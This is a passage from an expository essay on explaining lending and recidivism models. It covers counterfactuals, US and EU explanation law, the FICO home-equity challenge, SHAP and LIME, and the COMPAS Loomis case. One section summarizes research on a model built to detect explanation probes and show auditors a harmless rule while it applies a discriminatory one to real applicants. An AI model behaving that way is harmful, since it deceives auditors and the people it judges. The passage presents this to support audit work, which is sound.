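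find the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's score, t is the pass mark and d measures the size of the change. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the applicant scores 54. The company runs the model again with one more year at her current address and gets 57. With two more years it gets 61. It can then tell her that she would have passed if she had lived there two years longer.

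This statement is exact because the company has run the real model on those data, rather than a simplified copy that might behave differently in her case. The method works equally well on an interpretable model and a black box, since the company only needs to be able to run the model.

A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. Settling an old bill might also have taken this applicant past 60, as might a higher income or a different postcode. The company chooses d, which determines which change counts as smallest. If the applicant hears only that a higher income would have been enough, she won't learn that a different postcode would have been enough too, though she might want to dispute the postcode.

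The most useful counterfactual also depends on what she wants to do with it. "You would have passed if you were ten years older" is useless to someone who wants to qualify next month, but it could be very valuable to someone who suspects age discrimination. A counterfactual is also less certain as advice about the future than as a statement about the past decision, because the calculation changes only the years at her address. By the time she has lived there for two more years, her age and debts will also have changed, and the company may have replaced the model.

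A counterfactual must also be based on the profile that produced the refusal. If the agency had based one on the profile it showed CK, it would presumably have found that nothing needed to change, because that profile already indicated good credit.

### Principal reasons in American law

The United States has a much older requirement that lenders give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

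American law thus also requires a faithful explanation, but a less detailed one. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or why that matters. A European company has to describe how it used the data.

Even with a simple points system, the principal reasons are not obvious. The commentary allows several methods of choosing them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another with the average for all applicants. The following example uses invented numbers and a pass mark of 60.

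| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 25 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 17 | 7 |
| Payment record | 15 | 21 | 6 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | | 70 | |

Her main problem is her short credit history by the first method and her payment record by the second. Both answers are true, and the lender may use either. An interpretable model can therefore yield more than one correct list of reasons, but anyone can check how the lender arrived at its list. A black box has no such points to compare, so the lender has to get its reasons from a separate method, such as Shapley values, which attribute a share of one output to each input.

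The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are, and may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to identify those reasons accurately. It added in a footnote that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

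The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2023 circular on its sample refusal notices. It gave general reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

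Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted. A lender that cannot say why it refused someone is in the same legal position as before, though the bureau is less likely to act against it. Other regulators also enforce the law, and applicants can sue.

The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 through two final rules, which KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes. One narrows the data that lenders must report on loans to small businesses. The other took effect on July 21. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it removes liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts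 special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns refusal notices.

The first change could still make the reasons for a refusal more important. Under a disparate-impact test, figures on who gets loans can be evidence of a violation even if nobody knows how the model works. Without that test, an applicant who alleges discrimination depends more on finding out what the lender took into account. It is not yet clear whether the change will last. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) criticizes the whole rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the center is representing two organizations that challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

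Some states are adding their own duties. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's unpaid debt, but it would help less if the data are accurate, because a list of data does not show which items counted against her.

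### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors are also concerned with these models, because a bad one can lose a bank a great deal of money. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes how banks should validate their models, including by checking whether the design is sound, comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring the model in use.

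Validators can judge a model's design by examining the theory behind it. The agencies accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore support a black box by comparing it with a readable model, much as organizations would do under Rudin's weaker policy proposal. But the guidance contains no instruction to choose the readable model if the two perform equally well, and no standard for how faithful an interpretability measure has to be.

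The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, because the agencies consider these technologies new and quickly changing. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have to devise its own controls, and it would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons under Regulation B.

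The purpose of this guidance matters more to an applicant than its limits. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a model can predict defaults very well while the bank gives applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Validating the predictions would not reveal this problem, so somebody has to test the reasons separately.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

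The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, confirms in its notice *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* that systems evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

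Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, both conclude that it does not apply where the GDPR right does. CK would therefore have gained little from it. The GDPR right is limited to solely automated decisions, so Article 86 is more useful to an applicant who is refused by a loan officer after the officer weighs a score against the applicant's payslips and bank statements.

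BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, which seems reasonable because the purpose and wording are so close. It also hopes that explanations will reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation, but an explanation of one refusal is unlikely to show this. An applicant can learn that her postcode counted against her without learning how accurate the scores are in her district. Someone would need access to the model or to many people's results to find that out.

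The right's start date is hard to determine. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from the Austrian social ministry, gave it as August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the delay does not cover, and the amendment does not change the article, so its formal date is still August 2, 2026.

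Applicants may not be able to use the right from that date. The delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have delayed the right itself if they had wanted to.

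The other complication may last longer, because under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the delayed rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would also exempt a lender from Article 86, perhaps for years, if it keeps using an old scoring model. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. For now, a refused applicant in the EU has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

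### Do true reasons require an interpretable model?

These laws require a lender to give reasons that are true and that the applicant can use, but none of them says that the lender must use an interpretable model. The argument that a lender needs one to meet this requirement starts from the CK judgment, which requires the explanation to be concise and to describe the procedure the company actually applied. If a short description of a procedure is accurate, a person can follow the procedure, and a model that a person can follow is interpretable. A company whose model has no such description can send either the formula, which the Court rejects, or a simplification, which may be false, and it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. The imperfect post-hoc explanations that Rudin objects to would then be a legal problem, because some applicants would receive false reasons.

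This argument assumes that the applicant is entitled to a description of the whole model. She is asking about one decision, and a company can often give a short, exact statement about one decision even when nobody can follow the model that made it. Counterfactuals are the clearest example, and the Court expressly allows for them. Rudin's lending model with hundreds of rules is another, since a single rule that the applicant met is a complete reason for refusing her. The Court also said that companies need not always disclose the full algorithm, which would make little sense if the explanation had to reproduce it.

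An exact statement about a decision can still be an inadequate reason for it. Suppose that a model refuses anyone who has both a short credit history and high debt, so changing either fact reverses the refusal. A lender that can read this rule will report both facts. If the lender can only run the model, it may find that lower debt would have been enough and stop looking, and the applicant will never hear that her credit history also mattered. This omission is more serious under the American rule, which requires the lender to give every principal reason.

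The laws as written therefore permit black boxes, but they leave the lender to prove that the reasons it gives are true. If the lender uses a points system, an auditor can check the reasons in the notice against the applicant's points. A lender that uses a black box has to show that its explanation method finds the factors that actually affected the applicant's score, and it should not use the model to refuse people if it can't show this.

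## Home loan data: explaining a black box or replacing it

A lender that uses a black box to refuse loans needs a method for finding the factors behind each refusal. In December 2017 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, announced a public competition for such methods, with Google and five universities as partners. FICO's stated reason, quoted in Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, was that regulators would not let banks adopt machine-learning algorithms without explanations.

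FICO supplied records of home equity lines of credit, loans of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on a house. According to Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, the records cover 10,459 people who received a credit line between March 2000 and March 2002. Each record has 23 features from the borrower's credit file, such as the average age of the accounts and the share of the credit limit in use. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

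Lenders had approved everyone in the data, so there are no outcomes for people they refused, much as the pneumonia data contained no asthma patients whom doctors sent home. FICO had also resampled the records to balance borrowers who defaulted with those who didn't, so 52% of the borrowers in the data fell 90 days behind, although default is normally rare. If a model trained on these data predicted a 95% risk of default, that figure would be far too high for an ordinary borrower.

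### The team that replaced the black box

A team led from Duke University, which included Rudin, entered a model that needed no separate explanation. This fit the challenge text reproduced in OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), which asks for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". A later essay, as summarized in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, makes the entry sound more rebellious than it was by describing the contest's goal as building a complicated black box and explaining it, and saying that one team did not follow the rules. The team's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), reports only that FICO wanted explanations and not necessarily a model that people could read as a whole. The team added that a company might prefer a "secret sauce", and that they had perhaps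 served FICO's customers better than FICO.

FICO also asked that predicted risk move in only one direction as certain features increased. For example, a longer credit history should never raise the predicted risk. The Duke team built this rule into its two-layer model.

1. Cut each feature into a few ranges and give each range a number of points. For features with a required direction, the training procedure only allows points that rise or fall in that direction.
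2. Sort the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, such as past late payments or the age of the accounts. Each group has between one and four features.
3. Add up the points within each group and convert the total into a probability of default. Every subscale is thus a small risk model of its own.
4. Multiply the ten probabilities by ten weights, none of them negative, add them up and convert the result into the final risk.

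In symbols, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as in the pneumonia model:

r_k(x) = σ(b_k + Σ f_p(x_p)), summed over the features in group k

r(x) = σ(b + Σ α_k r_k(x)), summed over the ten groups

Here f_p gives the points for feature p, the b terms are constants and α_k is the weight of group k. This is close to the additive models used for pneumonia, with an extra layer. One subscale has a single feature, the "external risk estimate", where a higher number means a safer borrower. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give the fitted numbers, from which these points follow:

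| External risk estimate | Points toward default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

To explain a prediction, the team takes the two subscales that add most to the risk and the two conditions that add most within each. For a demonstration case with a 95.2% risk, this produced two conditions about late payments and two about the average age of the accounts, which was at most 48 months and at most 69 months. The first age condition implies the second, so an applicant would have received only three distinct reasons. The rule would also leave out a large factor in the third-ranked subscale. Although the model's arithmetic is exact, someone still has to decide how to summarize it.

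A more serious weakness is the external risk estimate. Davis and colleagues describe it as similar to a FICO score and concede that it may not be interpretable. They found that refusing everyone with an estimate below 72 was right 70.7% of the time, so the estimate alone provides most of what any model can predict from these data. Even if the model is fully readable, an applicant can see exactly how many points she lost for a low estimate without learning why it was low, because the estimate may come from a black box.

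### The judging

IBM Research won the FICO challenge, and according to FICO, its team scored highest in a test of the explanations. The test measured how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. A New York University team came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. Duke received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award.

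The winning entry was readable too. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) describes IBM's method, which searches the enormous number of possible if-then conditions for a very short list that predicts well. A tutorial for IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit applies a simplified version to the same data. The resulting model predicts default if the external risk estimate is 75 or less and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the estimate is 72 or less and the applicant has more than 17. Its predictions were right 69.7% of the time.

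FICO tested the explanations by having people use them, which many researchers don't do, but those people were data scientists. Nobody checked whether a homeowner who was refused a loan could work out what to contest, and a format that a specialist reads quickly may not suit her.

### Did readability cost accuracy?

Chen and colleagues (2021) and Davis and colleagues both compared the Duke model with black boxes on these data. Davis and colleagues, one of whom worked at FICO, set out to show that a black box could be explained, so they had less reason to favor the Duke model.

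| Model | Accuracy (Chen) | AUC (Chen) | Accuracy (Davis) | AUC (Davis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 | 74.1% | 0.810 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 | 74.8% | 0.814 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | | |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 73.8% | 0.798 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | | |
| One threshold | | | 70.7% | 0.706 |

Davis and colleagues write that their neural network outperforms the Duke model. Its lead of 0.6 percentage points, or about 12 people in a test set of 1,973, is smaller than the standard error of either model's result. However, their random forest did much better than the one in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so the Duke team may not have got the best performance from every model it compared with its own. These results suggest that the best models of both kinds perform about equally well.

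All the figures from Chen and colleagues in the table come from models given the Duke team's ranges instead of the raw features. On the raw features, XGBoost had an AUC of only 0.782 and logistic regression 0.771. Preparing the data well therefore mattered several times more than choosing among the best algorithms, which fits Rudin's experience with the New York electrical grid.

IBM's six-condition rule was less accurate. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, reports an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62. That AUC is odd, because a rule that only answers yes or no must have an AUC close to its accuracy when the two groups are almost equal in size, as the single threshold in the table does. The 0.62 probably reflects how it was calculated. The two-point accuracy gap between this rule and the Duke model is a better measure of how much performance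 is lost by using such a short rule.

### The usual alternative: Shapley values

Lenders that prefer the neural network most commonly use Shapley values to give reasons for its scores. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and a reference score.

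For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S have the applicant's own values. Equivalently, we can switch a reference applicant's features to the real applicant's values one at a time and measure how much the score changes when we switch feature i. The formula averages that change over every possible order of switching.

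Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods together under this idea and called the result SHAP. As *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) recounts, they proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.
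- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets nothing.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

Calculating SHAP values exactly is slow because the 23 features in the home equity data form more than eight million sets. SHAP programs therefore sample the sets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

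The three properties determine the shares only after someone has defined v. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee originally filled in the unknown features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Many programs fill them in without regard to the known ones. Suppose that a model uses only income, and that rent rises and falls exactly with income. Under the original definition, knowing the rent is as good as knowing the income, so the two split the credit equally. A lender that reported rent as a reason would be citing something the model did not use, which American law does not allow. The other definition gives rent no credit, but it requires running the model on people with high incomes and tiny rents, who may not exist.

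### From shares to reasons

A lender can turn Shapley values into a refusal notice by choosing a reference group, calculating the values, adding together those that belong under one heading, discarding any that helped the applicant and reporting the largest of the rest. According to Davis and colleagues, American credit-reporting law requires lenders to be able to disclose four key factors.

Changing the reference group can change the main reason, as it can for a simple points system under the American rules. For example, if score = 600 + 2a + b, an applicant with a = 40 and b = 30 scores 710.

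| Reference | Reference score | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (a = 50, b = 45) | 745 | −20 | −15 | −35 |
| Average approved applicant (a = 52, b = 60) | 764 | −24 | −30 | −54 |

The main reason for her low score is a when she is compared with the average applicant, and b when she is compared with the average approved applicant. The order in which the features change makes no difference here, because a and b do not interact. The first row shows why she did worse than most people, and the second shows why she did worse than those who got a loan. A refused applicant presumably wants the second explanation, but the lender has to choose the comparison because the calculation does not determine it.

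The ranking of reasons also depends on how features are grouped. Three features about the age of her accounts might have shares of −8 each. Listed separately, each ranks below a debt share of −20, but together they total −24 and rank above it. A lender that can choose the reference and the groups after seeing the results could usually avoid giving an embarrassing reason without writing anything false. Fixing both in advance and telling the applicant what they are would prevent this with almost no effort.

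Shapley values correct one fault of a counterfactual search, which can leave out a factor that lowered the score. Suppose a model starts everyone at 700 points and subtracts 40 from those with both a short credit history and high debt. A search may find that lower debt would remove the deduction, stop there, and omit the credit history. If the reference applicant has neither problem, the Shapley calculation assigns −20 to each factor, so the applicant learns about both.

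But she could easily misread the numbers. If the pass mark is 690, she might think that paying off her debt would add 20 points and leave her at 680, when it would add all 40 and take her to 700. The shares divide the shortfall fairly, but they don't predict what would happen if she changed something.

### LIME and applicants who could not exist

LIME, the other widely used method, approximates the black box with a straight-line formula that holds only near one applicant. It generates thousands of variations on her file, runs the black box on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the variations most like her file more heavily. These weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on debt means that more debt raises the predicted risk for people like her.

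In its original form, LIME varies each feature independently. Davis and colleagues used this method to generate 5,000 files from the home equity data and checked them against 12 rules that real files obey. The generated files broke an average of 2.6 rules each. In 4,383 cases, a number that cannot be negative was negative, and in 2,257, the applicant had more accounts in good standing than total accounts. When the team made the features vary together as they do in real files, the average fell only to about two broken rules per file. The explanation for a real applicant therefore still depended heavily on the network's predictions for files that no bank will ever see, which its training gave it no basis for handling sensibly.

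### Models built to deceive

Someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit those impossible files, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their model combines a discriminatory rule, a harmless rule, and a detector trained to tell real records from the variations that explanation programs invent. It applies the discriminatory rule to anything that looks real and the harmless one to everything else. Since LIME and the common version of SHAP base their explanations mostly on invented records, they describe the harmless rule.

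The team tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the German case, the hidden rule used only sex to determine the outcome for every real applicant, but the explanations often ranked an irrelevant feature first and sex lower or not at all. The trick worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

The experiment shows that an auditor cannot clear a model using LIME or SHAP output alone. It does not show that lenders disguise models this way, which they would have to do deliberately. A simpler test would have exposed the German model. In this test, the auditor changes only the applicant's sex in real applications and checks whether the decision changes. The altered applications still look real, so the detector passes them to the discriminatory rule. Reading an interpretable model would also have exposed the discrimination,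 provided that the auditor could confirm that the lender used that model.

### When methods disagree

Explanations made in good faith can also conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom regularly saw different methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. Many chose the one from their favorite method or could not say.

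Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. LIME's weights describe how a small change in the applicant's data would affect the prediction, while Shapley values compare the applicant with a reference. But disagreement also puts applicants at risk, because a lender can choose the method that gives the most convenient explanation and show them only that one.

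Retraining can cause a further conflict when two features rise and fall together, such as the age of the oldest account and the average age of all accounts. One trained model may rely more on the first feature and an equally accurate one on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model in use, so it puts the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one feature above the other, with no ties.

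The proof makes no assumption about the type of model, so it applies to interpretable models too. Retraining the Duke model could also shift points between the two ages. An applicant refused once is entitled to the reasons of the model that refused her, so a faithful explanation is enough. The shift matters more to someone who reapplies the next year with an unchanged file and gets a different reason. Treating features like the two ages as a single reason, as the Duke model's subscales do, removes most of the problem.

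### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more troubling result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For many methods and models, a user who sees only the method's output is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond if a feature changed.

Suppose two models score people only by the length of their credit history. Both give 580 to an applicant with five years of history and average 600 over all applicants, so her history has a Shapley value of −20 in both. If she waits a year, her score rises to 590 under one model and falls to 570 under the other. Shapley values compare her with the whole reference group, so they don't show how a small change in her history would affect her score.

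The theorem has several conditions:

- The method must be complete, which means that its shares add up to the whole difference, and linear, which means that in a model that is a sum of separate curves, each share depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP meets both conditions. LIME's weights need not add up in this way.
- The family of possible models must be "mildly rich", so that it includes models that bend as the two in the example do.
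- The user must have no strong extra knowledge about the data or about how the model learned.

Under these conditions, the result applies to two practical tasks: telling an applicant what to change and finding out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature. For very simple models, which the main theorem does not cover, the paper proves that the methods still mislead users with significant probability.

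The theorem leaves out extra knowledge such as FICO's direction rules. These rules forbid the model in which a longer history lowers the score, so the applicant knows that waiting can't lower her score, but not whether one year is enough. Someone has to run the model to find out, and the theorem places no limit on that. Davis and colleagues searched their neural network directly for changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, ruling out impossible ones, and found suggestions for 99% of the people in their test data.

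*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that a simple sum's failure to describe a highly nonlinear model is unsurprising. It proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and shows that crediting the group as a whole avoids the problem. This gives lenders another reason to report related features together.

### How much an explanation leaves out

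Selbæk and Hammer offer the best recent evidence for explaining black boxes. To rebuild a model's predictions, they read each feature's effect off an explanation and added up the effects. For SHAP and LIME, they first averaged many individual explanations into one curve per feature. They tested four explanation methods on four kinds of black box across 13 real datasets.

On average, predictors rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, compared with 54% for LIME. The differences were much smaller for predictions of the real outcomes.

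| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer take this as evidence against Rudin's advice, though they say it does not settle the matter. The black box is the most accurate model, and its explanation conveys almost as much as the additive model would have. A lender could apparently keep the extra accuracy and lose little understanding.

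The AUC figures must come from the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, since the other five have numerical outcomes. These eight cover breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, whether chemicals biodegrade, spam, and the quality of red and white wine. None is about credit. The team left out a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns have only two values, which makes the explanation methods impossible to tell apart. On the home equity data, the black boxes had no clear lead.

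The black boxes beat the additive model by 0.017 because they use interactions, such as a debt that matters only for people with short credit histories. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation made of separate effects cannot convey these interactions, so it leaves out the reason for choosing a black box. An applicant refused because of an interaction would get one of the least accurate explanations, even if the explanations were accurate on average over thousands of people. The additive model in the comparison also had no pair terms. The pneumonia researchers added ten to their model and kept it readable, and doing the same here might close some of the gap.

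### Beyond the home equity data

Other benchmarks support the view that interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and tuned all of them extensively. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though a black box could still be more accurate on individual datasets.

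Interpretable models now face stronger competition from a newer kind of black box. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It reads a lender's past cases together with a new application and returns a prediction, with no separate training on the lender's data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on average on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest alternatives, including boosted trees, that had been tuned for four hours.

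The cleaned home equity data have 9,871 rows and would just fit within the size limit. A method with a large average lead may not have a large lead on these data, because quite different methods all peak at an AUC of about 0.81, which suggests that the credit files contain little more predictive information. But the claim that black boxes have no advantage on tabular data rests mostly on comparisons with older black boxes, so a lender that relied on it in 2018 should test it again.

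TabPFN would also make reasons harder to give. The Duke model's points for an applicant stay the same until the team retrains it. TabPFN takes past cases as part of its input, so adding last month's borrowers to the table can change an applicant's score and the reasons for it. A lender would have to keep the exact table used for each refusal to check later whether the reasons it gave were true.

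## Predicting reoffending: whether a secret or complex model is needed

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must be able to state its principal reasons, but judges in some states may consider a risk score when sentencing a defendant even though nobody in the courtroom knows how a company calculated it.

The best-known of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates how likely a person is to commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff using the main version ask defendants 137 questions after an arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk and 8 to 10 means high. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the calculation as a trade secret. COMPAS has assessed more than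 a million offenders since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys and criminological research, without a machine-learning algorithm, though it often comes up in debates about AI. It is a black box mainly because it is secret. Rudin (2018) points out in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that, judging by the model's documentation, people could follow it if the company published it.

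### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and taking a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

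Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy because the method was secret. It described a group of similar offenders, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence. And it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. His report listed 21 questions with the answers on file, such as 12 previous arrests, and he could have challenged any that were wrong. But checking the answers does not show a defendant whether the program weights them sensibly. The court also had too little information to establish how the program used sex. Loomis believed being male raised his score, while the state believed the program only compared men with other men. The court allowed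 the use of sex anyway because it makes predictions more accurate.

The ruling limits how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

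- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- COMPAS was meant for prison and parole officials, not for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court can test that distinction only by reading the judge's own explanation. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered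 to file a brief about it, but the court had refused. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' rights. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### A wrong answer that was hard to contest

The court's reasoning assumes that a defendant who finds a wrong answer can do something about it. An article by Rebecca Wexler, archived in the AI Incident Database, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York. The parole board turned him down because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He worked out that one of the inputs was wrong, but he could not show how much the mistake mattered because he did not know how COMPAS weighted its inputs. He came before the board again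 the next year with the same score.

If Rodríguez had known the model's weights, he could have calculated the score himself. The company could also have settled the matter without revealing them, by correcting the answer and running the program again. European law accepts the same kind of check from lenders, in the form of counterfactuals. Rodríguez needed either a readable model or the right to have someone rerun the secret one, but he had neither.

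Long questionnaires make such mistakes more likely. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found many people in Florida with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. Some of these scores may come from typing errors and others may be what the company intended, but outsiders cannot tell which are which.

### Explaining COMPAS from outside

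In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* summarizes its findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black ones. ProPublica also fitted its own model to the scores and concluded that being Black raised a person's score even after allowing for sex and criminal history.

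Rudin, Wang and Coker object to that last step. ProPublica's model was a post-hoc explanation built with only some of COMPAS's inputs. For example, it left out the answers to COMPAS's 12 questions about work and education and its 10 about drug use. It also assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. If that assumption is wrong, the model can attribute an effect of age to race, because the Black and white defendants differed in age.

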